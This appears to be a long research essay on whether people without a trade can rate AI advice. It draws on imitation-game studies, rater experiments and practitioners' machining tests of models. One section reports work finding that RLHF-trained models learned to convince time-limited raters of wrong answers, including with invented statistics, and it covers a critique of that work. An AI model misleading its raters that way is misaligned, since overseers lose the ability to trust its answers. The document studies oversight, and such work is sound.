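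*A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) prints one of the exchanges. A sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or more outside it. The blind pretender replied that players are usually in the wrong position to judge, and that even a line judge could not see a gap of 1 millimetre. The pretender had lost their sight in early childhood and, Collins and Evans say, would not have come across tennis before then. The answer is sensible and would probably convince most sighted people, but the game did not test whether line judges really miss a gap of 1 millimetre.

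Arsal and colleagues used the game to study a practical task, crossing a street. Eight blind and eight sighted people described their thinking as they crossed, once truthfully and once while imitating the other group. Judges then read the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The researchers stopped asking judges to compare two answers partly because a judge who does so may be reacting to a poor answer from the real member of the group. Raters who compare two answers from an AI model have the same problem, since the better answer may still be bad.

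The researchers measured the judges' sensitivity, which in its simplest form is

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of genuine descriptions that a judge accepts, F is the share of imitations she accepts, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A judge who accepts 80 percent of both kinds scores 0. One who accepts 80 percent of the genuine descriptions and 30 percent of the imitations scores about 1.4. The measure is also useful for assessing people who rate advice, because raters who approve nearly everything don't score as well as those who can tell good answers from bad ones.

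Some of the judges were sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around safely, a position much like that of a site manager among roofers. Arsal and colleagues conclude that people can acquire the relevant tacit knowledge by immersion in the group that has it. However, the blind speakers averaged 47 years old and the sighted ones 27, so the judges may have picked up on differences in age as well as sight.

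### A sociologist among physicists

Collins also took the pretender's role himself, after about ten years of close contact with gravitational-wave physicists. A physicist set seven questions by email, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Collins (2016) reports in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that seven could not tell who was who and the other two took him for the physicist. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) gave the same count at the time. The blog post *faking versus making* wrongly says that all but one of the judges chose Collins.

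The rules made his task easier. The organisers banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. Collins and Evans say that someone also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. These precautions make sense if the aim is to test technical understanding, but the ban on mathematics excluded a large part of what physicists do. The nine judges also had to rely on another physicist's questions and could not ask follow-ups.

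Nine judges is also a small sample. If every physicist in the field had a 28 percent chance of recognising Collins, nine independent judges would all fail about one time in twenty. So the result is consistent with nobody in the field being able to recognise him, but it doesn't rule out that a quarter of the physicists could.

In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise, partly to find out how much he had forgotten. A physics professor at Cardiff set eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then graded the answers in random order. They scored each answer from 1 (the writer does not know gravitational-wave physics) to 4 (the writer does), so the maximum total was 32. The table gives the average totals.

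| Who graded the answers | Physicists in the field | Astronomers and astrophysicists | Social scientists | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other physicists in the field | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two physicists from other specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

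The graders in the last row come closest to lay raters. They gave their fellow social scientists as many points as the physicists, although specialists saw a ten-point difference between the groups. Collins concludes that all experts look the same to the public. Two graders are too few to establish that, but their grades are what we would expect from the theories of expertise.

Being a physicist did not guarantee that a grader could distinguish physicists in the field from the other groups. Of the two graders from other specialties, one gave the physicists in the field 25 points and everyone else 18 or 19, while the other gave every group between 17 and 19. If trades are similar, an excellent welder may be poor at grading plumbing advice.

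Collins could not do a calculation in the field, but his grades separated the physicists from the social scientists more sharply than the specialists' grades did. That supports his view that immersion in talk can teach someone to give technical answers and also to grade them. He was not a neutral grader, because some of the answers were his own, but after four months he recognised only two of those.

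Collins also made a mistake on a question about what kinds of noise a detector avoids by being underground and cooled. He thought that going underground helped mainly by getting the mirrors away from moving air, which exerts a changing gravitational pull on them. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground matter more and that avoiding them means digging deeper. Collins had missed the change and thought that all the physicists were wrong. A retired electrician could likewise mark down a correct answer if the wiring code had changed since he stopped work.

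### Ribeiro and Lima's case for practice

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a co-author of the 2006 experiments, took his doctorate under Collins and Evans, later spent a year working with Dreyfus, and has studied industrial work at first hand. Cardiff University's *Publications* describes his study of three interpreters who had spent more than thirty years helping a Japanese steel company pass its technology to a Brazilian one. The interpreters had to talk about steelmaking without doing it themselves, but they spent a great deal of time close to the work. Ribeiro calls this physical contiguity and thought it undoubtedly helped them learn to talk about steelmaking.

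In *The value of practice* (2016), Ribeiro and F. P. A. Lima turned that observation into an objection to interactional expertise. Collins and Evans set out the argument in their reply. Ribeiro and Lima hold that people who have only talked with practitioners, people who have also watched them and people who have done the work reach different levels of understanding. Their examples include trainees who found it helpful to visit their future workplace and translators who learned more by getting near the work. They say there is "not a single example" of anyone who became fluent through talk alone, and even Collins had toured gravitational-wave detectors.

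Collins and Evans reply that seeing the work may be an efficient way to learn its language, but not a necessary one. Trainees on courses that offered little contact with the work did not become fluent, but the courses weren't designed to make them fluent. They also point to the blind pretenders, who could not have learned about sight by watching. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can learn from talk alone. But efficiency also matters when choosing graders. If an hour on site teaches as much as a month of conversation, a grader who has had neither is far from competent.

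Collins and Evans illustrate how talk can convey physical facts by describing Collins's visit to a detector in Tokyo. Many physicists thought its unexplained noise came from light scattering off the inside of a long steel tube. His host told him this was false, because people could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. Collins later persuaded Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, that scattering was not the cause by telling him about the test. Sanders had not shaken the tube, and Collins cannot remember whether he had shaken it himself.

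This shows that a person can learn the result of a test by hearing about it. But Sanders already understood detectors, and the result was simple to put into words. Collins and Evans say that a visitor to a detector sees concrete covers, tubes and screens and learns almost nothing about what they mean. An apprentice plasterer on a building site can learn much more by feeling wet plaster drag on the trowel and seeing the marks that result. Gravitational-wave physics is an unusually favourable case for learning through talk, so Collins's success there is weaker evidence about trades than he might hope.

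Ribeiro and Lima also argue that the game measures the judge's skill more than the pretender's. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly believe they read traffic lights by lamp position, so a colour-blind judge can set a trap by asking about it. Judges who see colour normally may not know what colour-blind people believe about them, and so may not ask anything difficult. On this account, that might be part of the reason colour-blind people pass.

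Collins and Evans now agree that all three players affect the result. They reply that a judge who knows what the other group believes must have learned it by talking with them, which is itself interactional expertise. They also argue that pretenders still need to give plausible answers to whatever the judge asks. The objection still matters for anyone who relies on tradespeople to question a chatbot. An electrician who has trained apprentices knows which mistakes beginners make and can ask about them, while one who has always worked with experienced colleagues may ask only questions whose answers are in any manual.

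### Language models and spoken knowledge

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, argue that language models miss the conversations in which scientists first form their views. Models learn from what people write, and much of this talk takes place within closed groups of experts. Physicists learned largely through such talk to ignore a 1996 paper by Joe Weber, which linked gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves he believed he had found. Collins asked physicists about the paper and found that only he had read it, because they no longer trusted Weber. Collins reports that in 2015 the paper still passed a preprint server's automatic screening of submissions.

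Trades have conversations like this too. If a new roofing membrane starts to split after three winters, roofers may warn each other at the supplier's counter long before anyone publishes a warning. A model trained on brochures and installation guides would keep recommending the membrane. Models can learn some of this talk from online forums, however, and a developer could record more of it. The argument is strongest for recent problems that people discuss only in person.

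Collins and Thorne also use the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a variant that Colin Fraser called the "Dumb Monty Hall problem". About a year later, models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new human writing about the puzzle or to manual corrections, not to better reasoning. They then wrote their own variant and gave it to a panel of models and a panel of people. The two panels' responses differed starkly.

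They expect models to catch up on this variant too, for the same reasons. That makes their explanation hard to test, because they can treat a failure as evidence of poor reasoning and a later success as evidence of new text. A fairer test would use variants that nobody has discussed in print and compare newer models with older ones. The puzzle also requires no craft experience, so we can learn little from it about whether a model understands plaster.

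Overshadowing, as Collins and Thorne call it, applies more directly to trades. It happens when so much has been written about a standard question that a model gives the standard answer even after a small change in the wording has made that answer nonsensical. A model could make this mistake when a homeowner asks about old brickwork, recommending cement mortar because many pages do, even though the age of the house makes it unsuitable. Researchers could test for this by changing only the age of the house in the question and seeing whether the advice changes.

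*faking versus making* suggests that the value of learning from text may depend on the field. In mathematics, what a machine has read can lead it to theorems that nobody has stated, and the post describes language models' results there as very impressive. According to the post, models will probably have more difficulty in fields where authorities disagree and a result can be true at one time and false at another. Advice about a building often has the same difficulty, because the right answer depends on materials, weather and what previous owners did.

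### If the pretender were a chatbot

An electrician could play the same game with a colleague and a language model. If she couldn't tell them apart, that would show the model can talk like an electrician, but its advice might still be wrong. In Collins's own test, his explanation of why a detector should go underground was out of date, yet specialists gave him 25 points overall, only two fewer than the physicists. A mistake in one of eight answers hardly matters in conversation, but it could leave a metal case live if those answers were steps in a wiring job.

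A model could also fail the game even if its advice is good. It might write too neatly, quote the wiring code by clause number or explain things that electricians wouldn't bother to tell each other. One of the outside physicists gave Collins 19 points and the physicists 25, although specialists found them nearly equal, and Collins suspects that style was part of the reason. A model could also be identified because it is right where most electricians share a mistake.

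Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking electricians whether they think an electrician wrote each answer and whether they would let an apprentice follow it. Counting the answers that sound like an electrician's but that electricians would not let an apprentice follow would show how often fluent advice is bad. Someone would have to do the wiring to find out whether the electricians were right about which answers an apprentice could follow.

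## Experiments with raters who lack the expertise

The Imitation Game tests whether people can talk like specialists, but other experiments come closer to a lay rater's job. Researchers gave participants answers they could not fully check, asked for a verdict or a decision, and compared the results with experts' verdicts or a known correct answer. Most of these experiments used medicine, programming or reading comprehension, so their findings apply to trades only if raters would make mistakes there for the same reasons.

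### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment in which paid crowdworkers checked text from language models for seven kinds of error. Some of the prompts were how-to questions from WikiHow, and the rest asked for news summaries or product descriptions. A hidden instruction told the model to answer either cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, or assertively, as if it knew the topic very well. The researchers carefully marked a sample of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

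| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Answer assertively | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Even if every error they flagged was real and the researchers' sample was typical, they found at most 57 percent of the errors in cautious answers, 21 percent in ordinary ones and 9 percent in assertive ones.

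The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair, which left little time for searching. The researchers probably found more errors mainly because they were more careful, since nothing suggests that they were specialists in the topics. Care would not be enough to find a practical error, so lay raters may well do worse on trade advice than these crowdworkers did, but that is a guess.

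Crowdworkers also preferred confident answers overall. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with quality scores from a separate group, although better answers may sound more assertive. In another experiment with the same kinds of prompt, refusing to answer lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters like these would probably give a low score to a tradesperson who answered, "I would have to see it first."

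### Programmers who could run the answer

Programming is also a craft that people learn largely by doing, and programmers can often test an answer in seconds. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The programmers failed to recognise 39 percent of the wrong answers, although all of them ran at least part of an answer to check it. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35 percent of the comparisons, and 77 percent of those preferred answers were wrong.

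Seven of the 12 programmers said ChatGPT's clear, logical explanations had persuaded them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between knowing the topic and overlooking errors. The study had only 56 pairs of ratings, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The programmers often missed errors when an answer was hard to verify, for example because checking it meant reading long documentation, and most trade advice is even harder to verify.

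The version of ChatGPT in this study used GPT-3.5, which makes many mistakes that current models don't. The study is still useful evidence of how often people notice a mistake when there is one.

### Raters with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how training on human grades, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects the mistakes a model still makes. They trained models using automatic substitutes for those grades, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training.

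For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was correct. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests on it. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that people approved.

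| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. The raters did not put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. The raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and the trained model had become better at making up evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had invented.

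Faults in the experiment may explain much of the increase. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that Wen and colleagues had cut the passages so short during training that the model could not have worked out 86 to 88 percent of the answers. The reward model didn't see the passages at all. Training under those conditions has little chance of making a model more accurate, though it can still teach the model to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human raters often have limited information too.

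The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does. It is better evidence about raters, who approved most of the trained model's wrong answers to the reading questions, whatever caused the model to write them. It doesn't show how much the time limit contributed to these mistakes, because everyone doing the same task had the same limit.

The fault in the training would also be hard to avoid with trade advice. A reward model that scores advice about a concrete slab has the question and the answer, but not the slab. It can still reward correct textbook facts, but on anything that depends on the state of the slab, it is in much the same position as the reward model that was never given the passage. It is still unknown whether developers' models learn to bluff on such points. Researchers could study this by withholding site details from only some trade questions.

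### Lay and expert grades of the same answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared lay and expert opinions of medical answers more directly in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the model's answers. In one experiment, 96 lay people each read ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who had written the answers. They judged 95 percent of the model's accurate answers valid, 87 percent of its less accurate ones and 81 percent of the doctors'.

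These lay people were only slightly able to tell good answers from poor ones. They accepted 95 percent of good answers and 87 percent of poor ones, which gives a score of about 0.5 on the d′ scale that Arsal and colleagues used for descriptions of crossing a street. Some of the poor answers were not clearly wrong, since most of the physicians had marked them "maybe". The lay people also found the model's answers easier to understand than the doctors', which were often hurried and full of typing errors.

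Knowing who wrote each answer affected the physicians' own grades. Six physicians who did not know gave the model and the doctors similar scores, while three who did know scored the model lower. Anyone who asks electricians to grade a chatbot's answers against those of other electricians should also hide who wrote them.

Other medical comparisons show a less consistent pattern. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, young people rated ChatGPT's answers above those of health professionals for relevance and usefulness, while health professionals rated the two about equally. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten patients found all of ChatGPT's answers trustworthy. Experts scored the same answers 4.1 for accuracy on average, but only 3.7 in one scenario. The answers were mostly good, so the patients' trust was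 mostly reasonable, but the patients gave no sign of noticing where the answers were weaker.

Experts sometimes give higher scores than non-experts. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated answers from ChatGPT and from people 4.32 out of 5 on average, while clinicians from outside the specialty rated them 3.95. Someone who knows a subject well can recognise a good answer, while someone less sure may hesitate to give it a high score. So a lay rater who gives lower scores than an electrician isn't necessarily a more careful judge.

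In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience graded the same 70 ChatGPT answers about medicines without knowing the source. They reported factual errors in 45.7, 32.9 and 55.7 percent of the answers, respectively, so the number did not rise steadily with experience. With only one doctor at each level, the differences may be due to the individuals rather than their experience. But all three preferred the answers from the hospital's own physicians, so even a year's experience on top of medical training may have been enough to tell which source was better.

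Expertise in a neighbouring field may not be enough. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases in which an automated judge had disagreed with them, and read its reasons. Experts whose field was only close to the topic deferred to the judge more often than those whose field matched it. The matched experts tended to regard the disagreement as a matter of opinion. A plumber who grades advice about a roof may similarly accept a confident explanation too readily.

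Crowdworkers also had trouble judging something that can't be looked up, whether a reply to someone in distress is kind or dismissive. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48 percent of conversations with replies that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply showed understanding or validated the person's feelings. No two experts disagreed in this way. Having more crowdworkers makes it more likely that at least one will disagree with the experts, so the figure doesn't mean that half of them were wrong. The crowdworkers could at least read the whole conversation, whereas someone who rates trade advice can't see the job.

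Studies from farming and cooking are less informative about lay raters. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), agronomists rated several models' answers very highly, with no significant differences between the models. If experts approve nearly everything, lay raters can match them by approving everything, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would notice a bad answer. For *Losses that Cook* (2026), a hobby cook, a pastry chef and a baker compared pairs of recipes written by models and looked for concrete errors. This would be a good way to compare lay people with practitioners, but it would take many more than three people.

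### The Oxford trial

Raters usually grade answers to questions somebody else wrote. Chatbot users also have to work out what to ask and what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the latter group used a search engine or a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses.

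When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

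In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants gave the chatbot only part of the necessary information in their first message, and nine of those never added more. Across the whole trial, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations. About 34 percent of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct, compared with 38.7 percent of those in the participants' final answers, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

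The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better medical knowledge would lead to better results for users. They also replaced the participants with language models simulating patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, much more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

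The first of these failures seems likely to carry over to trades, because it happens when people don't know which details matter. The owner of a house from the 1880s won't think to mention the age of the bricks in a question about mortar unless he knows it matters. Homeowners do have an advantage over the trial's participants, who had only a written scenario, because they can look at the wall again or send a photograph. But a practitioner writing questions for a test of trade advice will probably include the age of the house without thinking about it. A model could then get high grades from practitioners and still give poor advice to homeowners, even if every grade was correct.

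### Missing steps and warnings

These experiments provide less evidence about omissions, partly because few of the researchers looked for them. The crowdworkers' checklist in Hosking and colleagues' experiment listed seven kinds of error, including repetition and bad formatting, but not a missing step or warning. A crowdworker who noticed that instructions for oiling a table didn't mention oily rags would have had no category for that omission.

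Programming offers a partial comparison, because a program that fails on an unusual input is like instructions that leave out a precaution. Both work until the unusual case comes up. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and did not try complicated inputs. In the main study, some wrong programs from the trained model passed all of the rater's three to five tests. The raters could run the programs, but they had to think of an input that would make them fail, as a lay rater would have to think of the rags.

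Kabir and colleagues found another sign that people overlook omissions. They used software to count different kinds of words in answers to 2,000 programming questions, and concluded that human answers warned about side effects more often than ChatGPT's did. But the programmers in their study rated the two kinds of answer about equally comprehensive. The word counts and the ratings came from different sets of questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

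A direct test with trade advice would be inexpensive. Researchers could take a practitioner's guide, delete one warning, and ask lay raters and practitioners to grade either the full version or the shortened one. Equal scores from the lay raters for both versions would show that they had missed the omission.

### Looking it up

The simplest way to help raters is to let them search the web. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who lacked expertise in the subject. Participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could research the claims online. One group also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In both groups, people became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance brought no overall advantage.

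The same could easily happen with the old brick house, because pages that recommend cement mortar are easy to find and a lay rater has no reason to look for a page that corrects them.

Searching worked better in the Oxford trial, where the control group named more relevant conditions than the chatbot users did. The control group was looking for an explanation and had not just read one from a chatbot. Raters may therefore do better if they research a question before they see the model's answer, though neither study tested this.

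### Non-experts working with a model

In a design called sandwiching, researchers choose a model that knows more than the non-experts in the study but less than experts. The non-experts use the model to answer questions, and the researchers score their answers against the experts'. If the non-experts get close to the experts' level, they must have used the model's knowledge without accepting all its mistakes. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone.

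Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a less impressive explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20, including eight that the model gets wrong. By answering those 20 and copying the model on the other 80, the person scores 78 without catching any of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right, although people may have talked longer about harder questions. What people already know helps less as models learn more.

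Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time and that people without specialist knowledge would find difficult. Half the participants read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

A sandwiching study on trades would need an expert answer to score against. That is easy to get for a wiring rule but harder for a damp wall, where a roofer and a plumber may disagree about the cause until someone opens the wall. Researchers would also need to find out what the participants already knew, because many people without a trade have painted a room or changed a tap, and a good score could come from that experience.

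### Critiques and debates

A second model can also write a critique of the answer for the rater. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. Whether raters benefit depends partly on which of these effects is larger.

Critiques are clearly useful for checking trade advice when they point out something the answer leaves out. If a critic points out that a guide to oiling a table doesn't warn about oily rags, a lay rater can confirm the danger by reading the label on the tin. A critique is less helpful when it contradicts the answer about whether a concrete slab is ready for trowelling, because both claims are confident and the rater cannot press a hand against the concrete to check. A rater who accepts every objection will also reject good advice.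 None of this comes from an experiment on trades, but researchers could easily test it by adding true and false criticisms to the same answers.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each debater made three short arguments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

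Judges chose the correct statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but with an average of about a hundred people in each experiment, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two statements. A weighted vote combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

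The results look better for claims about COVID-19, a subject most people had heard a lot about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy with debate, and language models role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent. Debate does not help every automated judge. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, though the drop could be due to chance.

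According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has beaten a single adviser when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate has not consistently beaten asking the judge directly. The text helps because a debater can quote the line that settles the question. Two models debating a question about wheel nuts could quote the car's handbook in the same way.

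They could not do it with the frozen air conditioner, because no document describes the state of that machine. The judge could still learn that the filter matters by following the argument. If the owner were available, the judge could ask him to take the filter out and look at it.

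## What practitioners found when they tested models on trade tasks

Few of the experiments on raters involved a trade, but practitioners have given models tasks from their own work and listed what was wrong with the answers. Their tests cover machining, device repair, welding and the maintenance of heating and cooling equipment. Several of the tests rely on one expert's opinion of what counts as a right answer.

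### A slender brass part

*Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, an April 2025 post by Karvonen, contains the most detailed list of errors. Karvonen is an AI researcher who has also machined prototype parts for rocket engines. He showed models a small brass part and asked for a detailed plan to make it on a computer-controlled lathe, which spins the metal against a cutting tool, and a mill, which cuts with a spinning tool. He says most machinists in a prototype shop would find the job routine.

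Most of the models failed before the machining began because they could not describe the part. They missed holes and flat faces or described ones that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about one attempt in four. Karvonen concentrated on Gemini's plans because the other models' mistakes might have come from misreading the picture.

The part is 3/16 of an inch thick, a little under 5 millimetres, and more than ten times as long. Machinists commonly take special care once a part is more than three times as long as it is thick. A thin bar bends away from the tool that presses on it and may start to vibrate, which machinists call chatter. Both spoil the surface and the dimensions. If a clamp holds a bar at one end and a tool presses on the other, the bar bends by

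y = 64FL³ / (3πEd⁴),

where F is the force, L the length that sticks out, E the stiffness of the metal and d the diameter. Doubling the length makes the bar bend eight times as far, and halving the diameter makes it bend sixteen times as far.

Textbooks recommend several light passes and a tailstock, which supports the free end of a part by pressing a pointed centre into it. Gemini suggested a tailstock when Karvonen asked about chatter. But the end of this part has little room for the centre, and the pressure can bow soft brass.

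Machinists often start instead with a much thicker bar, say 3/4 of an inch, and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, working from the free end towards the clamp. The metal between the tool and the clamp keeps its full thickness during the cut, and nothing presses on the finished thin section. A bar four times as thick bends 256 (4⁴) times less under the same force, but the real advantage is smaller because a deep cut pushes harder than a light one. Karvonen says that mentors teach this technique and that he has used it several times, although it contradicts the usual guidelines.

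Gemini also proposed an unworkable way to hold the part. It often suggested gripping one end in a collet block, which holds a round bar and can be turned in a vice. The plan was to machine the flats and threaded holes, then turn the block 90 degrees and drill a hole across the part near the gripped end. But that end would still be inside the block after the turn, so the drill could not reach it.

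The table lists more of the errors Karvonen found. The last column suggests what a grader would need in order to notice each one.

| Gemini's plan | What is wrong | What a grader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Drill the cross-hole after turning the block | The block covers the spot | A sketch of the set-up |
| Treat spot drilling, which makes a small starting dimple, as optional | The drill can wander on a curved surface and break | Experience, or a good drilling guide |
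| Use a standard spot drill | It would probably hit a nearby shoulder on the part before centring the hole | The sizes of both, and a reason to compare them |
| Measure the second operation from the raw end of the bar | Features may end up in the wrong place | Knowledge that a raw end is not an accurate reference |
| Let the finished part drop when the tool cuts it off | The fall can damage fine brass threads | A picture of what happens after the last cut |

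He later tried newer models, including Claude Fable 5, and saw little or no progress in mechanical reasoning, though they recognised more of the part's features. If a future model succeeds, the result may be hard to interpret, because his post describes the deep pass and the model could have learned the answer from it.

### How a rater could get both plans wrong

Suppose a lay rater has to compare two plans for the brass part. Plan A supports the end with a tailstock and takes a series of light passes. Plan B starts with a bar four times as thick as the finished part and removes the excess in one pass, turning fifteen sixteenths of that length into chips. The rater searches for advice on turning long, thin parts and finds pages that recommend plan A's method. Plan B looks wasteful and contradicts those pages, so the rater marks A right and B wrong. The rater is probably more confident after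 searching than before, as the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment were.

A rubric based on a textbook would lead to the same verdict. A reference answer from Karvonen would reverse it, but a grader who followed that answer closely might reject other plans that work.

Some errors in Gemini's plans can be noticed without experience. Anyone who patiently sketches the collet block will see that it covers the hole. Experience may also not be enough, since a machinist who never learned the deep pass might prefer plan A. Karvonen judged the models' plans by reading them, so his test does not show how often either approach would produce a good part on the first attempt.

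### Two parts on a lathe

Models did better in 2026 on a test with a more clearly defined task. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo, describes giving them engineering drawings of two parts and asking for a list of lathe operations in a fixed format. For each part he wrote 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks, such as whether rough cuts come before finishing cuts and whether each finished diameter is within tolerance. A plan's score is the percentage of checks it passes.

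A plan with a high score can still ruin the part. If a machinist trims the end of the bar and forgets to reset the lathe's position readout, every later cut will be in the wrong place. Andy therefore treats most scores below 100 percent as failures. The exceptions include using a four-jaw chuck where a three-jaw one would do, which only makes setup take longer.

A long plan is hard to get entirely right. If a model passed each of 40 checks 98 percent of the time and its mistakes were unrelated, about 45 percent of its plans would be perfect (0.98⁴⁰). At 95 percent per check, about 13 percent would be. One forgotten step can cause several checks to fail, so real mistakes tend to cluster, and perfect plans should be somewhat more common than these figures. Even so, a rater may be reading a plan with 38 good steps and two that would ruin the part.

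The models got many things right that Andy had expected to be difficult. They usually put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of the tolerance. He also offered them an aluminium bar that was just long enough for the part but left only 5 millimetres for gripping it and cutting it off. Every model avoided this bar every time. Gemini pointed out that one hole in the drawing was unusually short, but still planned to make it as drawn.

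The models' mistakes were often lapses, such as applying tailstock support correctly in one plan but omitting it from another, or reading a diameter of 12 millimetres as 8. Most models also tended not to plan far enough ahead. Cutting a part off cleanly requires turning the bar down for about 2 millimetres beyond the end of the part, and only Gemini usually allowed for this.

Models sometimes produced a working plan for the first part, but never for the second, harder part. There, they often returned nothing that Andy's software could score, apparently because they got lost in long reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 was especially prone to this.

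Andy also asked models to review their own plans, with either no guidance, one sentence about what to consider, or 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. None of these improved the scores. The hints resembled a rubric, so the result suggests that a model may not be able to grade its own advice from a list of criteria. A different model might have caught more mistakes.

In the two machining tests, Andy counts leaving out tailstock support as a mistake, while Karvonen thinks using it is often a poor choice for his part. Both can be right, because Andy's parts nearly fill a 28-millimetre bar and his drawings include a hole for the tailstock's point, whereas Karvonen's brass part is thin and soft. A lay rater who used the checklist from one job on the other would therefore reward the wrong advice.

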